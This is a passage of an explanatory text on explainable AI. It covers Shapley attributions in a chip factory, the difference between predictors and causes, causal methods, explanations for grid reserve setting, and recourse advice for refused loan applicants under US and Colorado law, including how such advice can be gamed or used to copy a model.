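*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes this path from ranking to trial at a Hitachi ABB chip factory in Switzerland. Making one type of transistor chip took 200 steps, and only a final test showed the yield, the share of chips that worked. To keep its real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst past batch scored 0 and the best scored 100.

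The researchers had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 past batches. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the yield, and computed a Shapley value for every measurement in every training batch. They then scored each process step $k$ by adding up the average absolute values for its measurements $P_k$:

$$\Theta_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

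Here $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the Shapley value of measurement $j$ in batch $i$, and $M$ is the number of batches. The score was below 0.1 for 159 of the steps. Step 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, scored 4.18, and step 166, which etches the surface, scored 2.30. The company had agreed to test two changes, so the researchers chose these two steps.

Nobody could set the measurements at these steps directly, but the factory's engineers suggested that the measurements depended on which machine did the work, and the company could choose the machine. The researchers therefore averaged the Shapley values for each machine. Two of the three implanting machines had averages of −13.4 and −11.4 points, while the third had +2.4. The averages for the four etching machines ranged from −13.5 to +1.6. The proposal was to send all wafers (the silicon discs that are later cut into chips) through the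 best machine at each step.

Past batches that had gone through both of these machines scored 22.7 points higher than the others, but they might have differed in other ways too. The company therefore ran an experiment on 24 wafers from one new batch. It split them into four groups of six and treated them identically at every other step. These were the rescaled yields:

| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
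|---|---|---|
| **Worst implanting machine** | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| **Best implanting machine** | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine alone added 47.5 points, and changing the implanting machine alone added 12.4. Changing both added only 47.8, because a good machine at one step can't save a chip ruined at the other. The ranking had put implanting first because it also reflected how often the factory had used the bad machines. After seeing the results, the factory's experts suggested that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers and that the two poor implanting machines contaminated them with particles.

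This is good evidence that the choice of machine affected the yield, because the four groups shared every other step. But each combination of machines handled only six wafers from one batch, so the experiment can't show how much a machine's performance varies from week to week.

The study's best-known result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, comes from a different comparison. It sets the group with both changes against the average of past batches, most of which had not gone through the worst machines. The company calculated it from the real yields, but the rescaled ones give nearly the same figure:

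$$\frac{86.0-82.1}{100-82.1}\approx 21.8\%$$

About half of all past batches scored above 85.5, so a score of 86.0 from six wafers was not unusual. The 21.7% could easily be too high or too low. In its favour, the two best machines' average Shapley values add up to a predicted gain of 4.0 points, close to the observed difference of 3.9.

The company then applied the method to a second product, and the yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. This comparison had no control group. The company had picked the product because its yield was low, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, and any other change that summer would also affect the figure.

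The study also does not show how much the explanations contributed. According to Senoner and colleagues, the company's usual tools had missed the faulty steps for the second product, and a linear model had missed the etching step for the first. However, with gaps of more than ten points, a table of average yields for each machine at each step might have exposed the same machines without a model. Nobody compared engineers who had Shapley values with engineers who didn't. Senoner and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with inspectors at Siemens.

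The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on correlations and can learn only from factors that have varied. If an oven has always been too hot, no past batch shows what a lower temperature would do.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports a similar case at another chipmaker. Engineers there wanted a small decision tree they could read, so the researchers used a neural network to help train a more accurate one. The tree's most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Ordinary changes in a factory could produce a rise that small, so a control group is needed to establish the cause.

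### The warning light

The most common mistake in using attributions is to treat a predictor as a cause. Suppose 10% of pumps have worn bearings. A warning light is on for 90% of the worn pumps and 5% of the sound ones. Within the week, 30% of worn pumps and 2% of sound ones fail. For 1,000 pumps, that gives:

| | Worn pumps | Sound pumps | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
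| Light on | 90 | 45 | 27.9 | 20.7% |
| Light off | 10 | 855 | 20.1 | 2.3% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 48.0 | 4.8% |

A model whose only input is the light correctly predicts a 20.7% risk of failure when the light is on and 2.3% when it is off. An explanation of the model therefore attributes its predictions entirely to the light. But if someone disconnects every light, the same 100 pumps still have worn bearings, and 4.8% of all pumps still fail. The model would now give every pump a risk of 2.3%, about half the actual rate.

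The light is still useful for choosing which pumps to repair, although the plant needs knowledge of bearings to decide what to repair. If it fits new bearings to the 135 pumps with the light on, and new bearings are as good as sound ones, the expected failures among those pumps fall from 27.9 to 2.7, and the total falls from 48 to about 23.

### What an attribution is about

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the values entered into a model. Those values cause the model's output, regardless of what causes what in the real world. An attribution can therefore describe the model exactly without showing how to repair a pump that the model monitors.

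Their main argument concerns how to fill in hidden features when computing Shapley values. Suppose two temperature sensors on a bearing always agree, each reading 1 (hot) half the time and 0 otherwise, and the model simply outputs the first reading. For a hot bearing, the output is 0.5 above average. There are two ways to divide that 0.5:

| Values used for a hidden sensor | Credit to first sensor | Credit to second sensor |
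|---|---|---|
| Those that usually accompany the known reading | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Those of all bearings, ignoring the known reading | 0.50 | 0 |

The first way gives credit to a sensor that the model ignores, because its reading helps predict the reading of a sensor the model uses. Janzing and colleagues prefer the second, which shows how the output changes when someone changes an input.

An attribution can also point in the wrong direction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the measured glucose is

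$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. Yet a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. With their figures, a reading of 130 means a probability of diabetes above 99% after 20 grams of carbohydrate, and below 0.1% after 100 grams. A hospital that took the negative value as advice would tell patients to eat more.

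The pump model could make the same kind of error. If a warm room raises the bearing temperature, a high reading is less alarming when the room is warm, so room temperature may get a negative attribution even though heating the room would not protect the pumps.

Martin and Haufe correct this by calculating what would happen if someone set the other features instead of observing them. The breakfast's attribution then disappears. Their method needs a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally can't provide. It also doesn't solve the problem of the warning light. Because the method still only observes the feature being scored, a light that reveals worn bearings would keep some credit.

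People's reactions can also hide a cause. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) studies a remotely operated machine that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. Sudden peaks in the load on its cable guide can force a costly second pass. Experts believed that speeding up caused these peaks, but records from 42 cables showed no consistent effect. The paper suggests that crews speed up only when conditions are good, or adjust the water jets first. If so, the records show that speeding up was safe when experienced crews chose to do it, and a rule requiring crews to go faster could cause the peaks they had been avoiding. The extra care that hospitals gave asthma patients distorted the pneumonia models in the same way.

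At a second wind farm, a layer of very dense soil appeared to protect against peaks. The model was simple, with a readable weight for each feature, so the researchers noticed the odd result and checked the cable's records directly. The effect was spurious, so they left it out of the advice to operators.

### Finding out what a change would do

Safety standards can raise the same need for causal evidence, and engineers have three main ways of getting it:

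| Method | What it estimates | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | The average effect of a change, from existing records | The change, the outcome and everything important that affects both | Nobody recorded a common cause, or an arrow is wrong |
| Experiment | The average effect of a change, from a trial | Outcomes for cases assigned to the change at random | Too few cases, or conditions unlike normal operation |
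| Treatment-effect model | Which cases benefit most | Many cases with and without the change, assigned at random or with all common causes recorded | Small groups give unreliable estimates |

**Causal graphs.** For the warning light, engineers would draw one arrow from worn bearings to the light and another from worn bearings to failure. The graph shows that they must compare pumps whose bearings are in the same condition. To estimate the failure rate with all lights off, they take the rate for each condition $b$ among pumps with the light off, and weight it by how common that condition is overall:

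$$P(\text{fail}\mid do(\text{off}))=\sum_b P(\text{fail}\mid \text{off},b)\,P(b)=0.30\times0.10+0.02\times0.90=4.8\%$$

The term $do(\text{off})$ means that someone switches the light off rather than finding it off. The calculation requires an inspection record for every pump and some worn pumps with the light off. Only 10 in 1,000 pumps are worn with the light off, so the 30% would be a rough estimate. If nobody has inspected the bearings, more data on the lights won't help.

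**Experiments.** Random assignment removes the need to know every common cause, because on average it balances them between the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pumps. If the plant tests new bearings only on pumps with the light on, the rate should fall from 20.7% to 2%, and about 42 pumps per group are enough. If it picks pumps regardless of the light, the rate falls from 4.8% to 2%, and it needs about 650 per group. A good predictor can thus make an experiment much cheaper even though it isn't a cause.

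The plant may not want to leave suspect pumps unrepaired. If its crew can't repair them all at once, it can repair them in random order and compare the repaired pumps with those still waiting. Similarly, a hospital can introduce a new procedure ward by ward in random order.

**Treatment-effect models** answer the question of who should get the repair. For a case with features $x$, they estimate

$$\tau(x)=P(\text{fail}\mid do(\text{no repair}),x)-P(\text{fail}\mid do(\text{repair}),x)$$

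Suppose pumps with corroded casings have a 40% risk of failure, and new bearings lower it only to 38%. A crew that starts with the highest-risk pumps will replace the bearings on 100 of these pumps and prevent 2 failures. Replacing the bearings on 100 pumps with the light on would prevent about 19. Hospitals have the same problem when they offer extra care to the patients with the highest predicted risk, who may not be the ones it helps most.

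Nobody can observe $\tau$ for a single pump, because the pump either gets the repair or doesn't. The model has to compare similar pumps, which takes a lot of data. The plant needs four times as many pumps to estimate the difference in benefit between two equal halves of a trial as precisely as the average benefit overall.

### Results from the grid and the seabed

Some decisions can be made without knowing what causes an outcome. Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, keeps generating capacity in reserve in case demand, wind or solar output differs from the forecast. Its engineers can't change the wind, but they can hold more reserve when the forecast is uncertain, and they need only a good prediction to do so.

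National Grid ESO, as the operator was then called, used to set its reserve levels with a calculation that it repeated twice a year. In 2021 it began to develop a model that recommends reserve levels from recent data and forecasts. Its *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2022) reports that the control room, whose engineers could not work with unexplained outputs, required explanations. The explanations are Shapley values for features such as wind speed, the previous day's demand and whether it is a bank holiday.

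NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that control room engineers received these explanations well. Their opinions had been hard to get because they worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings. The project eventually relied on an engineer seconded to the office who still worked one control room shift a week. Engineers also disagreed about how to display the data, so the dashboard lets them customise the display.

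The operator's 2022 report found that the model recommended about as much reserve overall as the old method, but matched the reserve better to the risk the company was willing to take. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* reports an initial average saving of 300 megawatts per settlement period, the market's accounting interval. That figure dates from before the model entered daily use, when NESO planned to run it beside the old tool for up to a year. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* lists a later project on regional reserves as running from September 2024 to January 2026. In its account of that project, NESO says the national model "has delivered" savings of hundreds of megawatts per period.

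Any operator can save reserve by accepting more shortages, so a saving in megawatts is meaningful only alongside how often the reserve ran short. The savings also come from the whole system, so they don't show what the explanations add. To measure that, NESO could hide the explanations on randomly chosen shifts and compare how often engineers overrule the model, and how often they are right to, with and without them. *Trustworthy AI series, part two*, by the Smith Institute, the contractor that helped build the model, says engineers can question the model's forecasts and keep the final decision, but gives no figures.

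The cable-burial study provides weaker quantitative evidence. Its model warned of harmful peaks up to three minutes ahead, and including the experts' confirmed beliefs roughly halved its false alarms. The researchers also replayed the model's advice against past records and estimated that following it would cut non-productive time by 11%, a figure they call indicative. The advice concerned speed, but past records can't show what would have happened at a different speed, and the study had been unable to establish speed's effect.

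Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that two US power companies saved $20 million by choosing better which power plants to run, and up to $100,000 an hour through forecasting. Like NESO's megawatt figures, these figures don't show what any explanations contributed.

Measuring that contribution requires records that many companies lack. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. For each pump alarm, the plant should store the readings, the model version, the explanation, what the operator and the engineer did, and what the engineer found on opening the pump. The last item is the easiest to leave out, but without it the plant can't tell whether the repair addressed the cause.

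## Telling people how to change a decision about them

People who are refused a loan usually want to know what they can do to get one. Researchers call the steps that would lead to a different decision *recourse*. Offering it can also help lenders, because staff can give callers useful advice, applicants may be less inclined to dispute the decision, and some may come back as customers.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if

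$$0.05\times\text{income}-0.10\times\text{debt}\ge 2$$

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 5 scores 1.5. To gain the missing half point, the applicant could earn 10 more or repay all 5 of the debt.

### What US lenders must disclose

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not advice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a written refusal must include either the specific reasons or notice of the right to them. If an applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days, the lender must provide them within 30 days.

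The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a decision against an applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Copying the key factors behind a purchased credit score does not meet the requirement. If an application passes the model but a human reviewer refuses it, the reasons must come from the human review.

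The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These two methods can give different answers (the averages are invented):

| | Income | Debt | Points from income | Points from debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
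| Average of those who just qualified | 52 | 6 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 3 | 1.9 | −0.3 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant is 0.6 points behind on income and slightly ahead on debt, so the reason is income. Compared with all applicants, the reason is debt. For a linear rule like this one, the differences are Shapley values with the chosen group as the baseline. Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant can't tell from either one how much would have to change. An applicant who is told only "income" might never learn that repaying the debt would have been enough.

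The CFPB issued two circulars on lenders' use of AI but withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The first, from 2022, rejected the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Under the second, lenders could not simply use the agency's sample forms if these did not reflect the actual reason for denying credit (ICBA, *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI*, 2023).

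The withdrawal left the regulation itself in place. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B, mainly by removing liability for practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group. It did not change the section on refusal notices, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), a column by a vendor's chief executive, describes a new circular on AI refusals, issued in May 2026. Lenders should look for the circular itself before relying on the column.

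States are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require a plain-language notice within 30 days of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced. People will be able to have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. Correcting data can be the easiest recourse. If the applicant had already repaid the 5, fixing the record would raise the score to 2.0.

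The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed in August that these notices also include the principal reasons. Under that draft, a generic reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough (Byte Back, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A federal notice will satisfy the Colorado law only if it also meets the state's requirements. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

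### Finding the nearest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, put the search for a counterfactual explanation into a form that ordinary training software can solve. The software keeps the trained model fixed and looks for an input $x'$ that is close to the applicant's input $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$:

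$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the applicant's real situation. As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. A change of 10 counts for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes also favours advice that changes only a few things.

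Suppose the MAD is 12 for income and 4 for debt. Earning 10 more then has a distance of 10/12, or 0.83, and repaying 5 has a distance of 5/4, or 1.25, so the search recommends earning more. In practice, the software starts with a small $\lambda$ and raises it step by step. At $\lambda=1$, the best solution is to change nothing. At $\lambda=10$, it is an income of 48.3, and at $\lambda=100$, an income of 49.8. An applicant who earned exactly 49.8 would score 1.99 and be refused again. The lender should therefore round the recommended income up and run the model on the result before sending the advice.

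Other distances would give this applicant different advice:

| Distance | Advice |
|---|---|
| Changes divided by the MAD | Earn 10 more |
| Total change in dollars | Repay 5 |
| Sum of squared changes | Earn 2 more and repay 4 |

Wachter and colleagues ran into worse problems with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. When they measured the size of a change by squared distance, the search set race, coded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the advice for one student included an earlier grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies brought the grades back into a normal range.

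For the Black students, the nearest counterfactual with a valid value for race always changed their race to white. This is useless as advice but good evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

### Advice that people can follow

Ustun, Spangher and Liu added the missing practical limits in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). Their method looks for the cheapest action $a$ within a set $A(x)$ of actions open to the applicant:

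$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\;\text{cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)\ge 2$$

The set $A(x)$ keeps some features, such as age, fixed and lets others change in only one direction. For example, an applicant can gain a qualification but not lose one. The set can also limit how far a feature changes, and the cost can reflect how hard each change is.

Suppose the applicant can repay at most 3 and earn at most 6 more within a year, and the aim is to find the smallest total change in dollars that would get the loan approved. Neither step is now enough alone. The smallest sufficient change is to repay 3 and earn 4 more, which gives $0.05\times44-0.10\times2=2.0$. If the applicant could earn only 3 more, the best possible score would be 1.95 and no advice would work. For a linear model, the software can prove that no change within an applicant's limits would be enough, so the lender can count the refused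 applicants in this position and compare the figure between groups.

Keeping race fixed makes the advice usable, but it hides the kind of evidence Wachter and colleagues found. A lender should therefore also run the search without restrictions, for its own audit.

Limits set for all applicants can still miss personal ones. Someone who cares for a parent may be unable to work longer hours, even if most applicants could. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes recent work that tailors recourse to individual needs. The simplest version is to ask applicants which changes are possible for them before running the search. This makes the conversation longer, and a hurried applicant may rule out a good option.

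### When one change affects another

People change their circumstances through actions, and one action can alter several features, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. If the applicant takes a better-paid job but has to borrow 4 for a car to get there, income rises to 50 and debt to 9, so the score is only 1.6.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera dealt with this in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) by searching for actions in a causal model instead of changes to separate inputs. The model contains equations for how one feature affects another, so the software can calculate all the consequences of an action before checking the decision. Suppose each extra thousand of income changes the applicant's debt by $\beta$ thousand. The extra income needed is

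$$\Delta=\frac{0.5}{0.05-0.10\,\beta}$$

If income doesn't affect debt, $\beta$ is 0 and the applicant needs 10 more in income. If the applicant uses 30% of any extra income to repay debt, $\beta$ is −0.3 and 6.25 is enough. If the applicant borrows 40 cents more for each extra dollar earned, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the applicant needs 50. Advice that ignores these side effects can therefore overstate or understate the extra income needed.

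This method requires knowing $\beta$. The lender's records may show that people with higher incomes have larger debts, but the lender can't tell from them what this applicant would do with a raise. A safeguard that doesn't require $\beta$ is to state the income and debt levels that would be approved: "We would approve an income of at least 50,000 with debts of no more than 5,000." The applicant, who knows about the car, can then judge whether the new job would be enough.

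### When the lender changes the model

Suppose the applicant earns 10 more, as advised, but the lender has meanwhile raised the threshold from 2.0 to 2.2. The new score is 2.0, so the lender refuses again. Repaying the whole debt would have failed too.

One solution is to look for advice that would work under every model the lender might plausibly adopt. If $\Theta$ is the set of those models and $t_\theta$ is the threshold for model $\theta$, the condition becomes

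$$f_\theta(x+a)\ge t_\theta\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

If the threshold could rise to 2.2, the applicant has to earn 14 more, or repay all 5 and earn 4 more. If the weight on debt could also rise from 0.10 to 0.12, the first option becomes 16 more, while the second stays the same because no debt remains. If the lender never changes the model, the applicant has made the extra effort unnecessarily. Preparing for more possible changes also leaves more people with no feasible route. The method fails if the lender makes a change outside the set it prepared for.

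The lender can bear the cost instead, by promising to apply the old rule for a year to anyone who follows its advice. It would then make some loans that are too risky under the new model. This arrangement seems fairer, since the lender decides when to change the model and can estimate what the promise will cost. A lender that won't make the promise should at least put an expiry date on the advice.

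Either approach requires knowing when the model changes, which can be difficult for a lender that bought it. The Colorado law will help because it will require developers to notify deployers of material updates. Deployers will also have to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include the model version behind each decision.

### A better score without a better borrower

The applicant could also reach 2.0 by moving the debt to a private loan from a relative, which wouldn't appear in any credit record. The score would improve, but the applicant would still owe the same amount.

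Recourse should preserve the relationship between the features and the true outcome, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. People who reach a score of 2.0 by following advice should repay as often as people who had that score all along. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default. If 95% of borrowers at that score normally repay, the lender earns an average of $450 per loan. If only 88% of those who reached the score by moving their debts repay, the lender loses an average of $320 on each loan to them.

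This can also make advice go out of date sooner. If many applicants improve their scores without becoming safer borrowers, the lender will see more defaults just above the threshold and may raise it. Applicants who had actually repaid their debts would then be refused too. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the behaviour it is meant to predict.

The proposed remedy is to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely. This again requires causal knowledge, about repayment as well as the features, which is hard to get because a lender doesn't see whether people it refused would have repaid. Its advice may also become more demanding, since the easiest ways to raise a score are often cosmetic. A lender can start by asking for proof that a debt is gone and tracking the loans it makes to refused applicants who return. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in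 the repayment rate from 95% to 88%, it would need about 245 of these loans and as many ordinary ones with similar scores.

### Whether people want the advice and act on it

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* summarises studies showing that people tend to see counterfactual explanations as more actionable than lists of important features, especially after a bad outcome. But counterfactuals that don't fit a person's needs may be worse than feature-based explanations. People also prefer personal plans to generic ones and are more satisfied when they can express preferences. This supports asking applicants what they can change, though their satisfaction with a plan is weak evidence that they will carry it out.

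*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to follow different plans after a refusal. Willingness was moderately correlated with the size of the change a plan required. Size is therefore a reasonable first guess at a plan's difficulty, but much of a plan's appeal depends on other factors. The experiment measured only willingness, not whether anyone acted or ended up better off.

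*Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests whether AI models can replace people in such studies. The researchers generated 200 plans for 39 refused applicants in a German credit data set and kept only plans that led to approval by the same model. This is a sensible way to compare ratings, but it doesn't account for the lender updating the model before the applicant returns. Using AI in place of participants also can't show whether a person would find a second job.

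A lender could test whether advice helps by sending every refused applicant the required reasons and adding advice to half of the letters at random. It could then compare the two groups' disputes, successful new applications and, later, repayment. If 10% of people normally succeed within a year and the lender hopes to raise this to 13%, it needs about 1,770 people in each group. The comparison should include everyone who received a letter, because people who follow the advice are probably more determined than those who don't and might have succeeded without it.

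### What the advice gives away

Advice that helps an honest applicant can also help someone who wants to game or copy the model. Wachter and colleagues note that counterfactuals and adversarial attacks on image classifiers are essentially the same calculation, a search for the smallest change that alters the output. An applicant can use the result to make a real change, such as repaying a debt, but a fraudster who learns from a letter that an income of 50,000 dollars is enough can forge a payslip for that amount.

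Precise advice also reveals the rule. Suppose the applicant's letter offers both options, an income of 50 with debts of 5 or an income of 40 with no debts. Both points lie exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, and only one straight line passes through them:

$$\text{income}=40+2\times\text{debt}$$

A competitor who sees this one letter and knows that the rule is linear can predict every decision. With 30 features, 30 suitable points on the decision boundary would be enough. A complex model takes more letters to copy, but each one still reveals more than a plain refusal. Finding the income threshold between 40,000 and 60,000 dollars to the nearest hundred would take about eight applications with yes-or-no answers, but only one with a counterfactual.

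Counterfactual explanations can also leak training data. Some methods use a real approved applicant from that data as the counterfactual, because a real person's combination of features must be possible. A letter listing that person's exact income, debts and postcode could identify them. Artificial examples reduce this risk, but the lender then has to check that they are realistic.

Lenders can limit the damage by rounding figures, offering only two or three options and watching for repeated applications that differ slightly. Rounding can mislead honest applicants, since someone who needs 50,000 dollars may be told to reach 55,000. Verification is better protection against fraud because it works even when everybody knows the rule. It also helps to use features that are hard to fake and affect repayment, because the easiest way for applicants to improve their result is then to become safer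 borrowers.

The law limits what companies can keep secret about a decision. A US lender can't leave out a principal reason for a refusal, but it can withhold the weights and thresholds. Colorado's law lets a deployer withhold trade secrets, but the deployer must tell the person that it has withheld information.
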